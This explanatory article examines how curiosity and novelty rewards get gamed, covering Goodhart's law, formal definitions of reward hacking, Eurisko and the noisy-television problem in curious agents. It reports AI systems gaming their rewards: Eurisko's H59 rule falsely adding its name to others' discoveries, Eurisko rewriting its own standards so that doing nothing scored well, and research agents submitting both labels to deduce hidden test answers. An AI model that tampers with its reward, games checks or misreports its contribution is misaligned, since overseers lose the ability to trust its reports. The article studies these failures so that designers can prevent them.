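# Gaming and degeneration of curiosity and novelty rewards

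## How rewards for curiosity, novelty and interest work and how they fail

A curiosity reward is a score that an AI system earns for finding something surprising, new or interesting, whether or not it helps with a set task. Designers have used such rewards since the 1970s, first for programs that invent concepts, later for agents that explore mazes and video games, and now for language models that propose research. They use them because nobody can specify in advance what a valuable discovery looks like, but a program can easily compute how wrong its own predictions were.

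Problems start when a system trains on a score for curiosity, novelty or interest, or when someone uses that score to select its outputs. Under continued reward, the output may degenerate, meaning that it drifts towards material that scores well but is worth little. The system may also game the reward, meaning that it earns a high score without producing what the designer meant to measure. A system can do this whether or not it represents it as cheating.

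### Why designers reward curiosity

In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The reward usually comes from outside the agent, such as a game score or a mark for a correct answer. An agent that has never received a reward has nothing to learn from, and Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) report in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that the method mostly fails when such rewards are scattered through the environment.

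Language models face the same difficulty. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that their training on reasoning problems typically scores only the final answer. *Count Counts* (2025) attributes repetitive, mediocre reasoning to these sparse rewards.

An intrinsic reward fills the gap. The system computes it from its own experience or output, such as how surprising or how new something was, and not from success at an outside task. The usual recipe adds the two:

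total reward = outside reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much curiosity counts. At zero, the agent is trained only on the task reward, and if the designer removes that reward, only curiosity is left to train it. A large β is risky even when the task reward is sound. *CDE* (2025), which adds a curiosity bonus to language-model training, caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward because an uncapped bonus might teach the model to write improbable and poor answers.

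Research adds a harder problem than scarcity, because a laboratory has to choose this week which of a hundred ideas to pursue but may not learn their value for a decade. Research value is what a question, idea or result contributes to knowledge or its uses, as informed people judge it over time. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) therefore treats true quality as something no one can compute. An automated research system instead optimises an evaluator, which is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the thing actually wanted. Human institutions also use proxies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of "being a good scientist", which becomes "impact", which becomes a citation count.

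Gaming and degeneration affect rewards for questions more than rewards for answers. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) divide research into answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and argue that work on language-model agents has concentrated on answering. That focus is understandable, because researchers can often check an answer. When a system chooses its own questions, a measure of interest may be the only reward available at that point.

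### Five things to reward

Designers have tried many formulas, but most reward one of five quantities.

- Surprise, or prediction error, is the gap between what a model expected to observe and what it observed.
- Learning progress is the rate at which prediction error, or failure at a task, falls with experience.
- Distance from earlier items is a number for how far a new behaviour, text or idea lies from those already on file.
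- Difficulty at the edge of ability earns reward for problems that a learner can solve some of the time but not reliably.
- A judge's opinion is a score from a person, or more often now from a language model, for how novel or worthwhile an item seems.

Researchers introduced learning-progress rewards to fix a problem with rewarding surprise. Pure randomness keeps prediction error high forever, even though an agent can't learn anything from it, so researchers began to reward decreases in prediction error instead.

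The shared vocabulary can mislead, though. The bonus in *CDE* grows with the model's uncertainty about its own wording. Amayuelas and colleagues object that this uncertainty concerns the model's output, not how the world responds to the agent's actions, and that a system can be unsure of its phrasing for reasons unrelated to what it knows. The objection seems right about discovery, since a high bonus is not evidence that the model found anything out. The bonus may still help a model try more varied solutions to a mathematics problem.

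### Goodhart's law

None of the five quantities is research value itself, so a designer who rewards one is betting that it will still track research value once the system starts pursuing it. Goodhart's law is the standard reason to doubt such bets. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The wording usually quoted now comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her paper *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) was about the audit of British universities, a subject close to this one.

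As a slogan, Goodhart's law combines several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four of them, which the research examples below illustrate.

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also chooses for the measure's errors. The top-ranked grant proposal is partly the one that drew generous referees.
- Extremal: at extreme values the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Papers that join two distant fields may be more interesting than average, but the most distant pairing of all is a random one.
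- Causal: acting on the measure does not move the goal, because the two were only correlated. Thorough reports tend to be long, and padding a thin one does not make it thorough.
- Adversarial: someone with goals of their own exploits the measure. An author who knows that a committee counts publications cuts one study into four.

Regressional error is the mildest of these and the only unavoidable one, since every inexact measure has it. Adversarial exploitation used to seem unlikely in AI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left it out on the grounds that the models of the time were too weak for adversarial strategies. That reason no longer holds, since Akhbari lists cases in which research agents submitted both possible labels for a hidden test item and inferred the right one from the scores.

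Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the worry into a definition. Reward hacking, in their usage, is what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π collects on average, with later rewards usually discounted. A proxy reward (1) and a true reward (2) form a hackable pair if the available policies include some π and π′ such that

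J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from policy π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is imperfect but safe, because no choice that scores higher on it has a lower true reward.

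Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the system may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For finite sets of policies, some useful and unhackable proxy always exists under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies in a corrected statement of the theorem. However, a designer who cannot compute the true reward cannot tell which proxy it is.

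The definition is strict, since a pair of rewards is hackable if even one change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test, under which hacking occurs only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the ordinary policy it started from.

### Picking the best of a hundred ideas

A small calculation shows how much harm scoring errors do even when nobody cheats. Suppose each idea has a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A judge's score equals that value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The judge scores 100 ideas and keeps the one with the highest score.

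The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the largest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any high score is error. The winner is therefore worth about 1.8, compared with about 2.5 for the best of the 100 ideas.

If the error is three times as large, its variance is 9, compared with 1 for value, so only a tenth of a high score reflects value. The winner's score rises to about 7.9, while its value falls to about 0.8. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the second batch was far better.

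| Ideas scored | Best true value in the pile | Winner with error of 1: score / worth | Winner with error of 3: score / worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 / 1.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 / 2.7 | 12.2 / 1.2 |

More searching still helps here, but the gap between a candidate's score and its actual worth widens as the search continues. Akhbari calls this an overfitting tax and notes that in an evolutionary search it depends on the total number of candidates scored, not the size of one generation. Agents can also widen the gap through runs they don't share. In one project Akhbari describes, AI researchers ran the same method many times with different random seeds and shared only the best run.

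This score is hackable by the strict definition because it puts some pairs of ideas in the wrong order, but it passes the looser test because even the winner worth 0.8 is better than an idea picked at random. The looser test is more useful for a laboratory that has only a noisy judge, provided that the errors stay normal.

Selecting the highest-scoring ideas can fail when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal curve. A judge who is usually about right but occasionally very wrong makes errors of this kind. An enormous score then most likely comes from one enormous error, which carries no information about the idea. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the ideas scoring above a threshold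 falls back to the average of all the ideas as the threshold rises, so extreme selection ends up no better than choosing at random.

They also simulated this selection, keeping the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 samples. In nearly every set-up, value varied twice as much as error, so the score would have looked reliable on ordinary items. With normally distributed errors, the value of the selected sample kept rising as the number of samples grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, in five of six combinations, it rose at first, then began to fall after roughly a hundred to a thousand samples. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose noticeably above zero.

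This result could be milder if value has the heavier tail, with a few ideas worth vastly more than the rest, as may well be true of research. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the score is then an excellent guide to value among the top-scoring items. The result could be worse if errors depend on value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which the least valuable items are overestimated the most, so harder selection drives the expected value to the bottom of its range. A judge who gives obscure prose the benefit of the doubt because they cannot follow it would produce something similar.

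Judges of research ideas would have to be tested to find out which case applies to them. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbot answers and found that the scores were broadly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but neither model was judging research.

The calculation also makes the usual situation look better than it is, because it assumes a fixed set of a hundred ideas. A system in training changes what it produces in response to the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's errors are likely to be worst.

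### Three kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues classify reward hacking by whether it acts on surface features, hidden shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the surrounding software. For rewards for interest, a coarser division is more useful because its categories match the remedies.

Sometimes the system works as designed, but the reward is highest for something worthless. An agent rewarded for prediction error will settle in front of a television showing static. A program rewarded for novelty can produce endless trivial variations, a problem that Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) relate to Goodhart's law in *OMNI*. The designer has to reward a different quantity in these cases, because guarding the reward more closely doesn't help when the logs are accurate and the agent hasn't tampered with anything.

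In other cases the rewarded quantity may be sensible, but the system alters the record from which the reward is computed. Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's discovery program, did this when one of its rules took credit for discoveries that other rules had made. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering, and distinguishes changing the reward function itself from changing the information that reaches it. One of its examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code through moves in the game, so a capable agent could set its own score.

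Some researchers distinguish reward tampering from gaming a reward function, whereas Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise. The distinction matters in practice because if an agent can edit the archive of past discoveries, the designer needs to block that access. A better definition of novelty won't prevent the edits.

The remaining failure occurs when an output persuades the judge scoring it without being good. *HARVE* (2026) catalogues the methods, mostly from legal writing: invented sources, real citations that do not support the claims, Latin maxims used as padding, and fluent but wrong answers. All of them have obvious counterparts in research proposals. A language-model judge also has its own blind spots, which a system can learn to exploit during training, and longer instructions for the judge do not necessarily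 remove them. Inspecting the log will not expose the fault, because the log accurately records the judge's mistaken opinion. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the judge, such as the assessment of an expert panel or the result of running the experiment.

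## Eurisko and the heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, developed Eurisko between 1976 and the early 1980s. It invented mathematical concepts, game strategies and circuit designs, and it could invent new rules for inventing them. Each rule had a score that affected how often the program used it. One of the first rules Eurisko wrote reached nearly the maximum score without discovering anything.

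### AM and the ratings that ran dry

Eurisko grew out of AM, the program Lenat described in his doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976). AM started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually help but aren't guaranteed to. Each concept was a record with 25 fields, such as its definition, examples and worth. Most fields started blank, and AM did nothing but choose blank fields and try to fill them.

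AM had no theorem to prove, so it used ratings of interest in place of a goal. It kept an agenda of possible tasks, with reasons for doing each, and repeatedly ran the task with the best reasons. Some heuristics proposed tasks and others estimated how interesting a concept was. When ten times as many items failed a test as passed it, one heuristic suggested that a looser version of the test might be more interesting. AM found very few pairs of equal sets, so it loosened "equal" to "has the same length as", a forerunner of number. It discarded dull results, filed mildly interesting ones under an existing concept, and gave the most interesting ones their own records, with new blanks to fill.

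Using these ratings, AM got from sets to multiplication, factors and prime numbers, and conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. Lenat said that AM found no mathematics new to humanity purely on its own.

AM then ran out of interesting work. According to a 2001 account by the journalist Michael Hiltzik, it fell back on rudimentary arithmetic and printed a warning that no task on its agenda had a priority above 200. The drop in ratings at least made the failure easy to see.

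In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) traced the decline to the way AM stored its concepts. Each concept was a Lisp program, and AM made new concepts by altering and combining these programs. Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a two-line definition often produced another sensible concept. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew to half a page, and the same small changes mostly produced nonsense. AM needed better heuristics to work with the longer definitions, but it had no way to create them.

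Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, found a further cause while partly rebuilding both programs at MIT. AM reached numbers through a heuristic called CANONIZE, which looked for a standard form that would make similar things identical. Given "same size" and "equal", it replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so that any two lists of the same size became equal. These lists of Ts were AM's numbers, although Lenat was the one who looked at them and named them. CANONIZE never worked again, because it could recognise only a few kinds of difference between lists, and a list of identical Ts had no structure left for it to work on.

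AM's ratings therefore looked better than they were. A crude measure of interest was enough while nearly everything AM could find was worthwhile, so its early success is weak evidence of how the same measure would perform on poorer material.

### Rules that rewrite rules

Lenat meant Eurisko to produce the new heuristics that AM had lacked. It stored its knowledge of each thing, whether a number, a weapon or a person, as a unit with named slots. One unit described the energy gun, a weapon in a war game. The value in its Worth slot, on a scale from 0 to 1000, had fallen from 500 to 100 because ships carrying the gun kept losing simulated battles. Another slot, MyWorth, held 400 and rated how useful the unit had been to the program, based on factors such as the processor time it had wasted and the analogies it had led to. The MyCreator slot held Lenat's name because he had typed in the unit.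 When a heuristic made a new unit, that unit's MyCreator slot held the heuristic's name.

Eurisko worked in three nested loops. It chose a broad topic, such as games or number theory, then a task from that topic's agenda, and then the heuristics to run on the task. Other things being equal, it preferred heuristics with a higher Worth. After each task, it recorded how long the task took and which rules succeeded.

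A heuristic was also a unit, so one heuristic could operate on another. In Lenat's example, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything that often succeeds. Eurisko therefore made a variant of H12 by changing an AND in its condition to an OR. The variant passed its preliminary relevance test much more often than H12 had, but it was truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's condition. Most of these rules were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded how it did. Two survived, one in a modified form.

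Eurisko took years to get this far. At first each heuristic was two long blocks of Lisp, one for its condition and one for its action, and changing them almost always made the heuristic worse. Lenat and the program split these blocks into many specialised slots, and as the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, useful variants began to appear.

The ratings seem to have worked fairly well on mathematics. In about 500 hours Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and Lenat reports that human inspection later confirmed that they were. He does not say who inspected them or whether anyone looked through the 800 rejects. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics, but Lenat was disappointed that none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory.

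### A Worth of 999

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko synthesised. Its Worth quickly climbed to 999, nearly the highest possible value. Lenat was excited and read the rule, but could not see what was so good about it. He then monitored it as it ran and found that whenever another part of the program made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

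The paper gives no formula for turning a discovery into credit, but H59's rise shows that rules gained from having their names on good conjectures. In an invented example of how this could work, six rules, including H59, each start with a Worth of 500, and every high-worth conjecture adds 20 points to each rule named on it. The other five rules make five such conjectures each, and H59 makes none, but its name is also on all 25.

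| Rule (invented figures) | Conjectures it made | Conjectures bearing its name | Worth before | Worth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five working rules | 5 | 5 | 500 | 600 |
| H59 | 0 | 25 | 500 | 1000 |

If the program instead split the 20 points among the names on a conjecture, H59 would also directly harm the working rules, each of which would gain 50 points instead of 100. H59 would receive the other half of the points and end at 750.

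Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent, because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code. If he had added a check that a rule had contributed to a conjecture before its name could go on the list, any rule could have edited the check or the log of contributions it consulted. Eurisko did edit its own code. It sped up parts of itself by replacing a slow equality test with a faster one. It later learned to make a change to basic Lisp data that wrecked the environment it ran in, and Lenat found that hard to stop too.

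This could have happened by accident. An alteration that disabled the safeguard would have raised the Worth of whichever rule benefited, making that rule more likely to run again. If the rule kept succeeding according to the program's own records, Eurisko could also have generalised it, which could have produced more rules of the same kind.

Lenat eventually set aside a small part of the code as a "meta-level" that no rule could edit, which protected any safeguard placed there. This gave up part of the original design, which let the program revise even its control structure. The loss was probably small, since Lenat reports that Eurisko's attempts to modify its own control code had always produced bugs.

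The paper does not describe the protected code or report whether anything like H59 appeared afterwards. Such protection stops a rule from forging the record, but a rule could still have gained undeserved credit by permitted means, such as adding a trivial step to every promising task so that it really was a contributor. The repair did not get a long trial either. Lenat had moved on by 1984, when he launched Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand (Liu, 2025, *Obituary for Cyc*).

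### Credit and interest

H59 exploited credit assignment, the step that decides which rules to reward for a result, by tampering with the record of which rules had discovered a conjecture. This changed neither the conjecture nor the program's rating of how interesting it was, so a conjecture rated 800 stayed at 800. A better definition of interestingness would not have prevented the tampering, because H59 would still have added its name to the better conjectures.

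*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI, describes some of Eurisko's heuristics as parasites that captured the criterion that scored them. "Parasite" fits H59, which depended on other rules to go on making valuable conjectures. "Captured the criterion" slightly overstates what H59 did, if the criterion means the program's standard for a good conjecture. H59 captured only the list of names that connected this standard to the rules.

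The damage could have spread, however. Worth influenced which rules Eurisko ran, so false credit could take processor time from the rules that were making the discoveries. If Lenat had not caught H59, it might eventually have reduced the number of good conjectures, and so the credit it could claim.

One way to detect such a rule is to remove it and see what is lost. In the invented example, the program makes 25 good conjectures with or without H59, but removing a working rule loses five. *Beyond Fixed Representations* calls for removal tests for a related purpose, to establish whether a system has really extended its own concepts, because an observer's impression that something new has emerged is poor evidence. Lenat, for example, thought highly of H59 until he watched it run. Removal is less reliable when several rules can do the same job, because removing any one of them then appears to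 make no difference.

A program can also assign credit wrongly without any exploitation. After the energy gun had lost many battles, Eurisko concluded that a weapon unable to hit anything at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was a good rule, but the main reason for the defeats was that ships could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless at any range. A score that counted only wins and losses could not have shown that Eurisko had misidentified the cause.

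### Rules against rules

Lenat describes another bug, which he thought even stranger. During what he calls a daring but ill-advised experiment, a heuristic arose that classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed Eurisko to eliminate them. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

This was luck, because if the rule had been two-hundredth on the list, it could have removed 199 others first, including any useful heuristics the program had taken months to find. Nothing in the story suggests that the rule earned a high Worth, so it is better described as a destructive rule with too much access than as a case of gaming. The incident does show that leaving rules open to editing made it as easy to destroy good ones as to promote a useless one.

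Lenat later recalled behavior closer to gaming, in an account quoted in a 1999 mailing-list post. He would leave Eurisko running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. The program had changed its own standards so that "making no errors at all" counted for as much as making productive discoveries. It then met the standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night. Lenat added a heuristic that explicitly forbade this and that Eurisko could not modify.

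In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the program had changed the reward function, whereas H59 falsified the information that reached it. Lenat again responded by putting something beyond the program's reach, but as he describes it, the new rule only stopped the program from shutting down and did not prevent the change of standards that had led to the shutdown. A program that still rewarded the absence of errors could have spent its nights on safe, trivial tasks, which would have been harder to notice in the morning than a stopped machine.

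### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko is known mostly for playing a war game in which the aim was to exploit the rules. In 1981 Lenat entered a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules, and the fleets then fight. Lenat added 146 units describing the game to Eurisko. Eurisko simulated battles, compared each winning fleet with the loser, and turned the differences into design rules for the next fleet.

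Most entrants arrived with about 20 large ships, each built around one enormous gun. The game's designers had modelled the problem on a computer and also concluded that about 20 large ships were best. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile launchers. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships and the enemy lost 5 in the first exchange of fire. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1. Opponents soon began to resign, one of them before either side had fired.

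Some of the design came from oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, which made the first such hit harmless. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. Eurisko had discovered it by accident when round after round of fire missed a lifeboat, the only survivor of a defeated fleet. In the final, Lenat pointed out that he could leave this ship in front while the others withdrew for repairs, and restart the battle as often as he liked, and his opponent surrendered. Stanford Magazine mentions another tactic, in which damaged ships destroyed themselves so they would not slow the fleet.

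The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. The 1981 runner-up had found such loopholes too and, by Lenat's own account, had a similar though less extreme fleet.

Lenat freely admitted that Eurisko had discovered loopholes rather than naval principles. He saw no harm in this because he wanted to win a tournament, which is reasonable, since the score measured what he was after. If a navy had used the same contest to choose real ships, the 101-person crew would have been an obvious case of gaming. The organisers, who were hoping for plausible fleets, might have called it gaming even in the tournament.

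The tournament also differed from H59's situation because the score was kept outside the program, so no fleet could add itself to the list of winners. Eurisko trained against an internal simulator and could in principle have learned to exploit an error in Lenat's version of the rules, but such a fleet would have had to face human opponents and a referee's reading of the rulebook. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before, and there were no practice rounds, so the 1981 result was a fairly demanding test of the simulator. Outside scoring cannot make the results matter beyond the game, though. Lenat (1983) notes in a companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, that a program experimenting in a simulated Newtonian world will at most rediscover Newton's mechanics, perhaps in another form.

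### How far to believe the story

The evidence for H59 is a single paragraph by Lenat, the program's creator. He printed neither the rule nor a record of its rising Worth, and he does not say how long it ran before he understood it. There is no particular reason to doubt him, since the story does not flatter the program and the mechanism is simple enough that something like it was likely in a system with editable credits. But one anecdote cannot show how common such rules were, and a similar rule that settled at a Worth of 600 might have gone unnoticed.

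During the 1,300 hours of processor time that Eurisko spent on the Traveller fleets, Lenat went through its output after every 12 hours or so of running, which would come to about a hundred inspections. He removed heuristics that he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". The Worth of a surviving rule thus reflected his taste as well as its record in simulated battles. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament win and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won without the other. At least in the fleet work, Eurisko's main protection against useless rules was Lenat reading them every morning. H59 was found in much the same way, when someone investigated a high score they could not explain.

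AM had already prompted an argument about how much outsiders could learn from such reports. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's thesis to illustrate a wider problem in AI, that of large, impressive programs whose theoretical content nobody has stated clearly. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance, and questioned whether its control structure was as simple as the thesis claimed. This mattered because Lenat credited AM's discoveries to its heuristics, and a complicated control program could have been partly responsible for them.

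The description of what counted as interesting lacked detail where readers would need it. One rule in the thesis rated certain conjectures as interesting if they were frequently used, but it didn't specify how often that meant or how many points frequent use was worth.

Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same year in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. They blamed some of the complaints on misreading and others on the unavoidable loss of detail in condensing long pieces of code into short English phrases. They admitted that the thesis contained a few genuine inconsistencies and that Lenat should have provided the code. Most importantly, they conceded that the small routines behind phrases such as "similar to" and "not often", which Lenat had regarded as trivial, held a good deal of heuristic knowledge and took advantage of the structure of elementary mathematics. If so, part of AM's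 apparent taste in mathematics came from code that readers of the thesis could not see, and nobody could tell how well AM's measure of interest would work in another subject.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, granted that AM had done interesting and novel things but called it a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures. This is a little hard on Lenat, since he returned to the question repeatedly and Haase's partial reconstruction was the kind of study Dietterich wanted. But without the original code, other researchers could not switch off one rule at a time and see which discoveries disappeared.

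Eurisko's source code turned up in November 2023. Lenat had said in later years that he had kept no copies, but his files were in SAILDART, an online archive of old Stanford files, where a password protected them until his death. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes finding them by searching for file names printed in the AM thesis. The files include AM, Eurisko and material related to Traveller. Another programmer then got Eurisko running almost unchanged, and *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for doing the same in Medley Interlisp, a modern version of the Lisp system in which Lenat wrote it.

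So far the recovery has shown that a version of Eurisko survives and still runs. Nobody appears to have published a check of the H59 story against the code. A check could start by finding the routine that credits discoverers and seeing whether the surviving version has the protected code around it. Reproducing H59 may be much harder, because a new run would follow a different path and lack the changes Lenat made by hand each morning.

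## Curious agents trapped by random noise

A curious agent that watches static on a television earns a high score, which researchers call the noisy television problem. Unlike Eurisko's H59, which earned its high score by falsifying a record, the agent does so without falsifying anything.

### A reward for wrong predictions

Agents of this kind have a second neural network, the predictor, alongside the policy. The agent observes x, takes action a and then observes x′. The predictor forecasts x′ in advance, and the agent's reward is the squared error of the forecast:

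r = ‖f(φ(x), a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here f is the predictor, and φ turns an observation, usually an image, into a list of numbers called features. In the simplest version, φ leaves the pixels unchanged. The predictor keeps training on what the agent sees, so its errors shrink in familiar places and the agent has to go elsewhere to get more reward.

Rewarding agents for prediction error can work very well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 54 games and simulations, mostly with no other reward. With one kind of feature, the agents collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. Two curious agents playing Pong learned to keep rallies going for so long that they broke the game's emulator. Burda and colleagues suspect that the agents did well partly because people design games so that a player who looks for new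 things also makes progress. Researchers can't count on natural environments to reward curiosity in the same way.

Randomness breaks the scheme, as an invented building with a screen and a corridor shows. At every step the screen displays one of 30 images at random, all equally likely. The agent codes each image as a list of 30 numbers, with a 1 in that image's place and 0 everywhere else. The best possible forecast puts 1/30 in every place, and its squared error is

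(29/30)² + 29 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.97

No amount of experience lowers this. The corridor is complicated but predictable, so its error starts at 4 and halves every 1,000 visits.

At first the agent gets about four times as much reward from the corridor as from the screen. After about 2,050 visits, the corridor's error falls below 0.97, and from then on the screen gives more reward. An agent that goes where the reward is higher never returns to the corridor, and leaves about a quarter of the corridor's original error unlearned. If the agent learned faster, so that the error halved every 500 visits, it would move to the screen after about 1,025 visits and leave the same amount unlearned.

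The screen doesn't have to be truly random to trap the agent. Burda and colleagues point out that a predictable process can have the same effect if a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or missing information makes it look random to the agent. A sequence generated by a short formula could hold an agent just as long as random noise if its predictor never learned the formula.

### From white noise to a remote control

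Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of curiosity rewards, recognised in 1991 that random noise can trap curious agents. According to *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022), he proposed prediction error as a reward in one paper that year and the first fix, a reward for learning progress, in another.

Rewards for learning progress were hard to apply to large problems. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They kept prediction error as the reward and tried to remove the noise from the features instead.

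"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" uses the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which an agent cannot predict and has no reason to care about. Its method relies on features meant to capture what the agent controls and what might affect it, such as a car with another driver, but to leave out things like the leaves. It learns these features by training a network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. The leaves don't help identify the action, so this training does not reward encoding them.

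Pathak and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game by replacing 40% of each image with white noise. The agent that used the learned features still got a perfect score at reaching a distant goal. An agent that predicted raw pixels struggled, although it had managed the same task without the noise.

In that test, nothing the agent did affected the noise, but Burda and colleagues ran one in which the agent could trigger it. They built a maze of nine rooms, started the agent in the room furthest from the goal and gave it a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Without a curiosity reward it never found the goal, and with one it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent a remote control, an extra action that switched the television to a random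 channel.

Learning slowed drastically, both with Pathak and colleagues' features and with features from an untrained network. In long runs, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently, so in this experiment the television severely distracted them but did not always trap them. The outside reward may have helped. In the invented building, if curiosity has a weight of 0.01, an agent would have to look at the screen about 103 times to earn as much as it would from reaching a goal worth 1 once. An agent with no outside task does not have this incentive to leave the screen.

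The remote control defeats the learned features because the network must detect a channel change to infer whether the agent pressed the button. It encodes each image separately, so it can detect the change only if different channels have different features. The features therefore encode the channel, and the predictor has to forecast which one will come next, which is impossible. The agent controls whether the channel changes but not what appears, so the television only partly fits Pathak and colleagues' aim of including whatever the agent controls in the features.

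The same trap exists in at least one unmodified Atari game, Bank Heist, in which the player robs banks in a maze. The banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and re-enters. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed videos of an earlier curious agent that repeatedly left and re-entered the maze while dropping dynamite. Its predictor could not forecast where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

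### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the predictor a different question. They took a neural network with random weights, froze it, and trained the predictor to reproduce its output for whatever the agent was looking at:

r = ‖f(x′) − g(x′)‖²

The predictor copies the frozen network g most accurately on images like those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that the agent has rarely seen anything similar. The output of g is not useful in itself.

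Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little experience, real randomness, a predictor that lacks the capacity or information it needs, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only lack of experience is a good reason to explore. Freezing the network removes the randomness, because a given image always has the same answer, and the designer can give the predictor enough capacity. In the invented building, the predictor would eventually learn all 30 answers and the screen's reward would fall towards zero.

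The method did well at Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are rare. Its average final score was 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human and 400 for an otherwise similar agent that forecast the next observation. The forecasting agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. In these experiments the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the predictor could not predict whether one more step would carry the agent through. The repetition could happen anywhere, but at the doorway it changed the entire image on screen, and the agent had learned to stay where the randomness most affected what it observed.

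Once the agent with the frozen network had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing near things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that such moments are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. If so, this failure differed from watching static, because the reward measured rarity, and danger made these moments rare without making them more worth seeing.

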